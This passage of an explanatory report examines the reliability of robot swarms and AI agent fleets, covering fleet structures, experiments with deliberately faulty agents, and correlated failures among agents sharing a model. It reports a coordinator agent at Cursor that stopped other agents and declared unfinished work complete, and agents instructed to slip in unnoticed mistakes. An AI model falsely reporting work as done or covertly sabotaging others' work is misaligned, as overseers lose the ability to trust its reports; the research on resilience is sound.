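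Changing any of these assumptions can change the limit considerably. The limit exists only because repair time grows with the size of the swarm. If repair always took 15 minutes, 40 robots would have a reliability of 0.993, compared with 0.97 for ten, because the share of failed robots is less likely to rise far above its average in a larger swarm.

Some swarm designs do benefit from size. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes a system in which robots agree on information and record it on a blockchain, a shared ledger. The system tolerates 4 faulty robots out of 12, or 16 out of 48. If one robot in ten is already faulty, the smaller swarm can survive three more faults and the larger one eleven more. However, agreement requires the holders of two-thirds of the voting weight to take part, which is harder to arrange in a large swarm. The proposed remedy is to use smaller committees within the swarm.

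*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) reports simulations of another design with up to 250 robots. The steady-state error rose only slightly with swarm size and stayed below half a metre. The largest swarms had up to 1,500 seconds to organise themselves, while swarms of 125 or fewer had 500. The tests varied swarm size and not the number of failures, so they show that a large swarm can work well but do not measure how quickly it recovers.

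Bjerknes and Winfield expected their result to apply to any swarm in which failures can outpace repair as the swarm grows. Even if it does not, their one counterexample refutes the claim that swarms are scalable by default.

### Team work and parallel work

Bjerknes and Winfield limited the k-out-of-N model to team work, which depends on robots interacting. For parallel work, which any one robot could finish alone, *k* is 1 and the simple redundancy formula is a fair guide to whether the job will ever be finished, but not to how long it will take. If nine out of ten robots sweeping a field fail, the last one can still finish, but it will need about ten times as long. Someone with a deadline would need to set *k* higher, even though the robots do not depend on one another.

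Carlini's coding agents were doing parallel work while they fixed unrelated bugs. When agents each write one part of a program, their work is closer to team work, because the program may not run until all the parts fit together. A fleet may switch between the two during a single project, so it may not have one value of *k*.

### What one would have to measure in an AI fleet

Using the model for AI agents would require three measurements: *k*, the failure rate, and the repair time at several fleet sizes.

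Researchers could estimate *k* by disabling agents until the results were no longer acceptable. They would have to repeat this for each kind of task and fault, and in fleets of different sizes, to avoid extrapolating from one size as the Bristol model does. A simple count would still be misleading in a fleet where one agent approves all the others' work, since losing that agent matters more than losing any other.

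The failure rate may not be constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that it is, and he now thinks it falls as a task goes on. The k-out-of-N formula still works if a measured survival curve replaces the exponential, but the calculation must then include how long each agent has been working. An agent brought in as a replacement halfway through a task could start in the riskier early stage. The average rate might also fall only because the agents with the hardest tasks fail first, without any individual agent becoming safer over time.

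Repair time is probably the hardest to measure. In *MTTR-A*, Barak Or (2025) adapts two standard engineering measures to systems of AI agents and tests them in 200 runs with simulated faults: the mean time to recover from a fault and the mean time between faults. His formal definition counts recovery time from when the system detects a fault, whereas the Bristol work counted from when the robot failed. If an agent gives wrong answers for an hour before anyone notices, Or's measure leaves out that hour, when the agent may do most of its damage.

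Or's system-level figures are also averages over agents, which hides the effect of fleet size. Suppose each agent has a fault every ten hours and recovers in six minutes. His reliability index, which is one minus the ratio of recovery time to time between faults, is 0.99 for a fleet of any size. But a fleet of 100 such agents has a new fault about every six minutes, so on average one agent is recovering at any time. Using the Bristol model would require knowing how long the whole fleet takes to clear a faulty agent's influence, including any work that other agents based on its mistakes, and whether that time grows with the fleet. The derivation for robots can't be used to work this out, because a fleet of AI agents has no physical diameter.

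Even good measurements of all three would not be enough if agents tend to fail together. Every formula here multiplies the members' individual probabilities, which is correct only if their failures are independent, and that is doubtful for agents that share a model.

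## Central and decentralised AI fleets with a faulty agent

In a robot swarm, signal range and line of sight largely determine which robots a failed one can influence. In a fleet of AI agents, the developer chooses who receives each agent's output and whether anything checks it on the way, which affects how much damage one faulty agent can do. Fleets with a coordinator tend to do better in experiments with deliberately faulty agents, but most of these experiments test a faulty worker with a healthy coordinator.

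### Four ways to connect agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared four common structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They normally used three working agents and added an orchestrator where the structure needed one.

| Structure | Who receives an agent's output | How the fleet arrives at a result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Independent | A component that combines the results | It joins the outputs together without comparing them |
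| Centralised | The orchestrator | The orchestrator assigns work, checks what comes back and can ask for more, for up to five rounds |
| Decentralised (peer to peer) | Every other agent | The agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and some other agents | The orchestrator decides, but agents can also consult each other |

None of these fleets is local in the sense used for robot swarms. In the decentralised fleet, every agent hears from every other, which is manageable for three agents but would require 9,900 one-way connections for 100. Independent agents know only their own work, but they never react to one another, so they have no group behaviour. Workers in a centralised fleet may also know very little about the whole, but they act on orders. In a local fleet, each agent would talk only to a few neighbours, as in the network that *MeshHeal*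 studies. Most results for "decentralised" AI fleets therefore come from small groups in which every agent hears from all the others.

### What "swarm" means in AI products

Many AI products call any group of agents a swarm. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) examined how much of the term's original meaning this usage retains. They rebuilt two classic swarm algorithms in OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for creating groups of language-model agents.

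One algorithm simulates a flock of birds. Each bird keeps its distance from close neighbours, moves towards the average position of those nearby and matches their average velocity. The conventional program calculates these movements with simple arithmetic. The new version sent a language model three prompts per bird at every time step, one for each rule. Even with three birds and five steps, 30 runs required 1,350 prompts and took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long as the conventional program's 3.5 seconds. The birds were also worse at staying together and keeping their spacing.

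The other algorithm imitates ants that choose between a short and a long route and leave a chemical trail for later ants. Towards the end of 18 steps, the language model chose the short route every time, compared with 73% for the conventional program. But the model's prompt included the current step and instructions to choose almost at random early on and favour the better route later. The conventional program had no such schedule, and it chose the short route about 98% of the time by step 200. It completed 30 runs of 500 steps in ten seconds, while the language model needed 27 minutes for 30 runs of 18 steps.

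Averaging a few positions doesn't require a language model, so the 300-fold difference can't be used to estimate the overhead of fleets that write code. More importantly, each agent in these programs carried out one rule rather than representing one bird or ant. A fault in the agent that handles spacing would presumably affect the whole flock, whereas a robot swarm would have one faulty member. The flocking prompts also listed the other birds and left the model to disregard distant ones. Rahman and colleagues consider the agents' inputs local, but a flock of three is too small to show whether they would stay local in a larger one.

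The word "swarm" has an even looser meaning in product descriptions. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* applies it to Cursor's centrally directed fleet of planners and workers. Fortune (2026) called an earlier version of the fleet an "orchestra", which is closer to how it works.

### Fleets compared with a single agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each fleet had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so any gain had to come from how its agents were organised.

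| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | Not given |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
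| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | Not given | Not given |

The changes are relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

The task mattered more than the structure. A financial question is easy to split, because one agent can look into news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. Making an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A centralised fleet assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between them used up budget. Fleets did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and structures.

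Fleets also gained little or nothing once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, which is the paper's most statistically robust finding. This result may not apply to large coding fleets, because developers usually give them far more computing power than a single agent gets.

The choice between a leader and peers made a fairly small difference on most benchmarks. In web navigation, decentralised fleets led by about three percentage points. Kim and colleagues repeated that benchmark with three newer models. The two kinds of fleet tied with GPT-5.2. The decentralised fleet scored higher with Gemini 3.0 Pro (50% to 44%), and the centralised one scored higher with Gemini 3.0 Flash (48% to 40%).

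Even real differences can be hard to attribute to structure, because changing who talks to whom often changes how much information the agents have. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to separate the two by running five structures on 100 prediction-market questions with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, no pair of structures differed significantly, though a sample of 100 could easily miss a modest difference.

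### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent fleets amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised fleets only 4.4 times. These figures can't be multiples of the number of wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on 53% of tasks on average, and twice that would exceed 100%.

The figures are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated as they worked. The paper's simpler, task-level measure is the fleet's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows the ratio calculated from their average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

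| Structure | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The paper presents these averages as covering all six benchmarks, but the single-agent and centralised figures match the averages for only the first four. Including the last two lowers them to about 45.5% and 44.0% respectively, which is slightly less favourable to the centralised fleets.

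The trace-level figures are also hard to interpret. They are highest for independent agents, which never communicate and have a coordination failure rate of zero in the same paper. Kim and colleagues say this is because nothing corrects these agents' mistakes before the final output. In their statistical model, error amplification did not predict success once they accounted for other properties of the fleet, such as its efficiency.

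Their breakdown of mistakes gives better evidence that checking helps. Independent agents omitted needed information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% in decentralised fleets and 8.3% in centralised ones. Contradiction rates fell in the same order, from 16.8% to 11.5% to 9.1%. Most of the improvement came from having either a leader or a peer check the work. Hybrid fleets had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for decentralised fleets and 1.8% for centralised ones, which suggests that adding a second route for messages creates its own problems.

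All of these were mistakes that the models made in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues did not deliberately make any agent faulty.

### One faulty worker

The most direct test of faulty agents is older. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, first reported their results in 2024, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. They compared three structures, using two existing systems for each:

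- In a linear structure, each agent passes its work to the next, as on an assembly line.
- In a flat structure, agents exchange messages in both directions, with nobody above them.
- In a hierarchical structure, a higher-level agent judges or directs the others' work.

The researchers made one agent faulty at a time and did not tell the other agents. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or used a language model to put errors into a fifth of the lines in each of its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging text quality.

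| Structure | Average score without a fault | Average score with one faulty agent | Points lost | Share of score lost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 | 9% |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 17% |
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives the losses as percentages, but they are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The hierarchical systems probably benefited from redundancy as well as from having an agent in charge. In one of them, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is faulty, the healthy judge still sees the other's answer. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer, so there was no second version to compare. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. A centralised fleet whose workers each do a different part of the job has an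 orchestrator but lacks this redundancy, so it may lose much more to a faulty agent.

A smaller test with GPT-3.5 allows a cleaner comparison. Four agents worked on the arithmetic puzzles, either as a leader with three workers (a star) or with everyone exchanging answers (a complete graph). The star scored 36% without faults and 30% or 28% with a faulty agent, depending on how the researchers introduced the fault. The complete graph scored 28% without faults and 20% or 16% with a faulty agent. On a test of only 50 questions, this means the star lost three or four correct answers and the complete graph lost four or six, which is too small a difference to establish much.

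Huang and colleagues also tested other models. With Llama 3.1 70B and rewritten instructions, the hierarchical structure lost 9 points, the flat one 38 and the linear one 62. When they put errors directly into messages, the hierarchical structure again lost the fewest points, but the flat one did worse than the linear one. On the arithmetic puzzles with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the hierarchical structure lost 18 or 4 points and the linear one as many as 64. The hierarchical structure therefore kept its advantage across several models, though all date from 2024 or earlier.

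Better models did not always make a fleet safer. When one agent was instructed to make mistakes that the others would not notice, linear systems lost 17 points with GPT-3.5 and 37 with GPT-4o, which was better at following instructions, including this one.

Less obvious errors also did more damage. In programming, the average score fell from 65 to 39 when the faulty code ran but did the wrong thing, and to 48 when it broke the rules of the programming language. One linear system that ran its code through a compiler lost 35 points when the code ran incorrectly, but less than a point when it broke the language's rules. Adding a comment that the bug was already fixed led agents in all six systems to accept wrong code.

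Some injected errors even improved results. In one case, an agent noticed the injected error and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older, undetected mistake. Other agents can respond to a fault they recognise, much as a swarm can deal more easily with a dead robot than with one that is stuck but still signalling.

### Coding fleets with and without a leader

Companies have run far larger fleets than these, and two have tried doing without a leader. Cursor's agents had equal status and shared one file and a lock, but they slowed each other down badly. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't solve the problem. The agents had a tool for waiting until another agent finished, but they rarely used it.

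Carlini's 16 agents had no leader either, yet they produced a working compiler. One likely reason is that each agent claimed its task in a separate file, so a stalled agent would hold up only that task. In Cursor's project, an agent that stalled while holding the lock could hold up the whole fleet. Carlini's agents also had tests that showed what still needed fixing. *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, an online explainer, describes them as usually choosing the "next most obvious" problem. The two projects also used different models and had different goals, so comparing them can't show which factor mattered most.

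Carlini's fleet still needed outside help when all its agents got stuck on the same bug in their compiler. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the extra agents became useful again once the test program gave them separate groups of files to work on. The test program was in effect doing part of an orchestrator's job by dividing up the work.

Cursor moved much further towards central control. In the later design that Lin describes, a main planner can create other planners for parts of the project. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Workers cannot contact one another, which limits whom a faulty worker can mislead directly, but its code still goes into the shared project.

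The fleet ran better when it tolerated some mistakes. At first, Cursor required every change to be completely correct. A single typo could stop the whole fleet, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. As with anchoring in a robot swarm, the healthy members' reactions caused much of the delay. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady once agents could carry on and rely on another agent to fix the problem, although he doesn't give a figure. He suggests a final clean-up before release.

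Central planning did not prevent every coordination failure. Later in 2026, Cursor asked an older and a newer version of its fleet to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. Both versions had planners and workers. Running the model Grok 4.5, the older fleet accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts (incompatible changes to the same code) before Cursor paused it less than two hours into the run. It also built three separate packages for SQL, the language used to query databases. Lin calls this problem "split-brain", where planners unaware of each other solve the same problem in different ways.

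The newer fleet had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Its planners recorded decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts between workers. Cursor made many other changes at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped. Some of these changes also made the agents share more dependencies. For example, every agent now starts by reading a guide that the agents write, and a wrong entry there could mislead all of them.

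### When the coordinator is faulty

A coordinator can catch its workers' mistakes, but in a purely centralised fleet nobody checks the coordinator's own. Cursor encountered such a failure unintentionally in an intermediate design, where one agent planned the project, assigned the tasks, reviewed the code, merged the results and decided when the work was finished. The agent went to sleep at random, stopped other agents, created too few tasks and declared the project complete when it wasn't. This partial failure was especially harmful because the agent kept running and the workers still depended on it. Lin concluded that the agent had too many jobs, and Cursor divided them among several agents.

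A healthy coordinator can also be a bottleneck. Cursor once had a single agent check and merge the work of hundreds of others, but it held up the fleet so much that the company removed it.

Few experiments have made a coordinator faulty on purpose. Huang and colleagues did so in two systems with GPT-3.5, by rewriting the instructions of an agent that gives work to others:

| System | Programming score without a fault | Faulty worker | Faulty agent that gives out the work |
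| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Camel (two agents) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT (five agents) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 22.0 |

The faulty instruction-givers did more harm, but the difference was only about seven or eight of the 164 problems. In Camel, which Huang and colleagues classify as flat, one agent instructs another and reviews its answers. MetaGPT is linear, and its product manager works near the start of the sequence, so neither instruction-giver was a full orchestrator.

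They also tested a hierarchical system, AgentVerse, on the 50 arithmetic puzzles. Inserting errors into the solver's messages reduced the score from 28% to 20%. Making the critic faulty too reduced it to 14%, and making the planner faulty instead of the critic reduced it to 12%, a difference of one puzzle. When the faults came from rewritten instructions, the score was 14% with a faulty solver and critic, but 2% with a faulty solver and planner. The planner was never the only faulty agent, so these tests don't show how much damage it would do alone.

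Kim and colleagues tested weak orchestrators, a milder problem than faulty ones. On the web navigation benchmark, they paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company. A weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than the reverse in all three cases: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. Good workers seem to matter more than a good orchestrator when no agent is faulty. But a weak orchestrator can still pass on good results, whereas a faulty one might discard them or misdirect every worker.

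The same tests offer some support for decentralised fleets. Centralised fleets that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below fleets made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed decentralised fleets scored 2 points above their equivalent baseline. Huang and colleagues found the reverse, with hierarchical systems coping better than flat ones. Group size may partly explain the difference, since three peers can outvote one weak member but Camel's two agents cannot. Mixing models may also lower scores even when no model is weak. The centralised fleet that fell furthest below its baseline combined two strong models from different companies.

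Developers can add a separate agent to check the other agents' messages. Huang and colleagues tested an "inspector" that intercepts and corrects messages. In one linear system, combining the inspector with instructions for agents to challenge each other's work recovered up to 96.4% of the score lost to a faulty agent. But an agent that can rewrite every message is another single point of failure, and Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty inspector.

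They also did not make the leader of the star faulty, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If each of the four agents is equally likely to be the faulty one, the leader is faulty a quarter of the time. If a faulty leader always reduced the score to zero, the star would still average 22.5% with rewritten instructions and 21% with errors put into messages, compared with 20% and 16% for the complete graph. A developer who cares more about the worst case might still prefer the complete graph, because one faulty agent could reduce the star's score to zero, while the complete graph answered 16% of the questions correctly in its worse test.

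## Failures shared by agents built on the same model

A spare agent is useful only if it keeps working when the others fail. Agents in a fleet often run on the same model, follow the same instructions and read the same files, so a fault in any of these can make them fail together. Experiments have found correlated failures in many kinds of task, and such failures can remove most of the benefit of spares.

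### What the agents have in common

| What the agents share | What can go wrong for all of them at once |
| :- | :- |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Every agent misreads the same kind of question or writes the same kind of bug. |
| Prompt template | An ambiguous or mistaken instruction sends every agent in the same wrong direction. |
| Tools, including tests | A faulty test approves the same bad work from every agent. |
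| Data sources | An outdated page gives every agent the same false fact. |
| Provider (the company that runs the model) | An outage stops every agent, or an update changes how they all behave. |

An outage is usually easy to notice because the agents stop. In the other faults, which are partial failures, the agents keep working, and their agreement with one another can look like confirmation that they are right.

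Running the agents on different models removes the shared weights and sometimes the shared provider, but nothing else in the table. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents on different models typically still have the same prompt template, the same source of evidence and overlapping training data, and that duplicating the last agent in a chain can't correct an error that every duplicate receives from an earlier stage.

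Identical robots also share software, so a bug in the controller would be in every robot. Winfield and Nembrini left such design errors out of their analysis and expected them to be much harder to analyse for a swarm than for a single robot. A language model has far more places where such a bug could occur than their simple controller did.

### The common-cause model

Safety engineers have a standard way to calculate the effect of shared faults, which Tunctürk and colleagues apply to AI agents. Suppose each agent fails with probability *p*. The common-cause fraction, *γ*, is the share of that probability that comes from a cause striking all the agents at once. The shared cause therefore occurs with probability

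c = γp

When it doesn't occur, each agent can still fail independently, with probability

q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Dividing by 1 − *c* keeps each agent's total failure probability at *p*. If three agents vote and the majority wins, the vote fails when at least two of them are wrong:

F = c + (1 − c) · [3q²(1 − q) + q³]

With agents that each fail 5% of the time, the results are as follows:

- If no failures have a shared cause, *c* is 0 and *q* is 0.05. The vote fails 0.7% of the time.
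- If half of the failure probability has a shared cause, *c* is 0.025 and *q* is about 0.0256. The vote fails about 2.7% of the time, and nearly all of that comes from the shared cause.
- If all of it has a shared cause, the vote fails 5% of the time, so three agents are no better than one.

Adding agents reduces only the independent part:

| Common-cause fraction | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents | Lowest possible |
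| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 0.59% | 0.50% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.69% | 2.52% | 2.50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Adding agents cannot reduce the vote's failure rate below the shared part, *c*. Even a small shared part has a large effect in a large group. With nine agents and a common-cause fraction of 10%, the vote fails about 150 times as often as the independent calculation predicts.

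The component that counts the votes also puts a lower limit on the system's probability of failure. If the component fails with probability *v*, the whole system fails with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*, which can't be lower than *v*.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the vote fails whenever two agents are wrong. If their wrong answers differ, no answer has a majority, and the system can at least report the disagreement. The formula is therefore most accurate when agents tend to make the same mistake.

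Correlated failures can also help. In the k-out-of-N model, they do harm when a group needs only some of its members, but they help when it needs all of them. Suppose three agents each write an essential part of a program, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three agents succeed 86% of the time. If all the failures have one cause, all three succeed 95% of the time, because they fail together in the same 5% of cases. Identical agents may therefore make poor backups for one another but still do well at work that needs every member.

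### How often two copies fail together

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together and varied what the agents had in common. The main experiment used 18,000 short retail and financial tasks, in which one agent did its part and handed the result to another. Ordinary program code, with no language model, then checked whether each agent had followed fixed rules, such as calculating a refund correctly or including a required disclaimer.

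The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b, a fairly small model from Mistral. The second ran on the same model, on a smaller Mistral model or on a Google model, and each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent's model | Second agent's failure rate | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed | Odds ratio |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | about 780 |
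| ministral-8b (same company) | 50.8% | 73.6% | about 130 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different company) | 36.9% | 79.5% | about 110 |

With two copies of mistral-small-24b, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions. Both failed on 2,177 of these (90%), so a second copy would have been a very poor backup for the first. If the copies had failed just as often but independently, that share would have been about 24%.

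However, both agents followed their rules on 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38% predicted if they had succeeded or failed independently. Correlation is therefore a benefit in work that needs every agent to succeed.

The odds ratio measures how strongly two agents' failures are linked. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so a ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. Changing the model reduced this ratio to roughly a sixth or a seventh of its original value. Changing the company as well made no statistically clear difference in the main experiment, and the evidence from two smaller ones was mixed. The share of joint failures was higher for agents from different companies than for agents from the same company, but it is a less reliable measure here because ministral-8b was weaker than the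 other models and often failed alone, which lowers the share.

A handoff can cause joint failures, since the second agent has to work with whatever the first produced. The agents in the smaller experiments never saw each other's output, but in one experiment two copies of mistral-small-24b still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions where either failed. Most of the overlap can therefore occur without communication. Agents can also fail together because they copy each other's errors.

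Bhardwaj and colleagues used only one alternative model from each company, so they can't settle whether a fleet should buy models from several companies. The alternative models also differed in ability, which the odds ratio only partly corrects for. All the missions ran on a single day and covered only two kinds of work. The researchers disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the results, but the difference between using the same model and using a different one appears on all five measures they report.

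An odds ratio above 100 between different models means their failures were still very far from independent. This is probably partly because the missions varied in difficulty, and almost any model of this size failed the hard ones.

### Why more copies stop helping

Copies of a model don't give identical answers, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Voting can remove the errors this causes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 19 out of 20 questions but only 10% of the time on the remaining one. A single copy is right 86% of the time on average. A vote among very many copies is right 95% of the time, because it corrects the occasional errors on the 19 questions. On the remaining question, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

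*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that the accuracy of a vote among copies approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. It also uses a formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between votes, where 0 means independence and 1 means the votes always match. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*. The paper reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from one model. At 0.53, a thousand copies count as fewer than two independent votes, and at 0.97 as barely more than one.

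*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves the same limit in another form. If each agent is right with probability *p*, the variance in the share of correct votes falls towards *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, not zero, as agents are added. This limit corresponds to the floor in the common-cause model. The effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a group provides, not how accurate it is, so a thousand copies of an excellent model may be worth only two votes and still nearly always be right.

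### Programs written from the same specification

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's output. The method can greatly improve reliability if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes a direct test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

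Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates implied only about 126 if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain the overlap. A more likely explanation is that some parts of the problem are difficult for almost everyone.

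Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Its supporters criticised the study anyway, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests, and 27 of those passed a million more without failing. There were 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with an expected 115.

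Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent system gave limited protection against shared failures. Among pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system.

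When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other programs nearly always outvoted it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173, much closer to the group average of 131.

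The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed faults that only one program had, but it gave almost no protection when two of the three programs had the circle mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of problems: 224 programming exercises, with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%.

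Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Groups with mixed prompts achieved 44% of the possible improvement, compared with 41% or 42% for groups with a single prompt. This suggests that a fleet gains little if its agents differ only in their instructions, for example if one is told to be cautious and another creative. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed, where developers often want a backup.

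Groups of five programs from one model were nonetheless more reliable than mixed groups, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because the stronger models produced more of the programs that passed the preliminary tests, so more of the single-model groups came from them. A group from a good model can be more reliable than a mixed group even if it gains less from voting.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

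A fleet can also waste its extra agents even when none of them makes a mistake. Carlini's 16 agents could each do the work correctly, but as a group they got stuck on one bug while compiling the Linux kernel because they were all doing the same work.

The agents' shared model may have contributed to the collisions, since each agent usually chose the most obvious next problem, and copies of a model are likely to agree on what is obvious. But the task probably mattered more. The kernel was a single large job that exposed every agent to the same bug, so agents on 16 different models might well have collided too.

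Carlini separated the agents' work by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the agents' compiler were not the source of the problem. If it failed, the test program could narrow down the cause by replacing more of those files with GCC's versions. Each agent could then find and fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required further tests.

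Carlini also stressed that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. All 16 agents relied on the same tests, so a mistake in the tests would have been a shared cause of failure that adding agents could not correct.

### Three models reading chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues tested a vote among three agents, each running a different model: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The agents read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a substance, which are standard codes for dangers such as flammability. An answer counted as correct only if the complete list matched the agency's. Each agent read nine pages ten times. The researchers excluded three of the 270 calls, which failed because of an error at Gemini's provider.

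None of the agents made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table shows the results for the other seven substances and the estimated failure probability over all substances, assuming that 80% of those in real use have several statements.

| Agent or group | Wrong answers on substances with several statements | Estimated failure probability |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
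| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| Majority vote, as predicted from the three agents | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |

Voting protected well against the weakest model and corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. But it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone, which made no mistakes. A developer who could identify the best model in advance would have gained nothing from the other two. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a group with its best member instead of its average one.

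The one failed vote began when a provider fault caused a call to Gemini to return an error. That left only two agents, and the rule then counted a hazard statement only if both reported it. Qwen left one statement out, so it was missing from the result too. The researchers' model didn't include this fallback rule.

They also estimated that if the voting component failed 5% of the time, the group's failure probability would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That would remove most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model. No voting component failed at that rate in the experiment.

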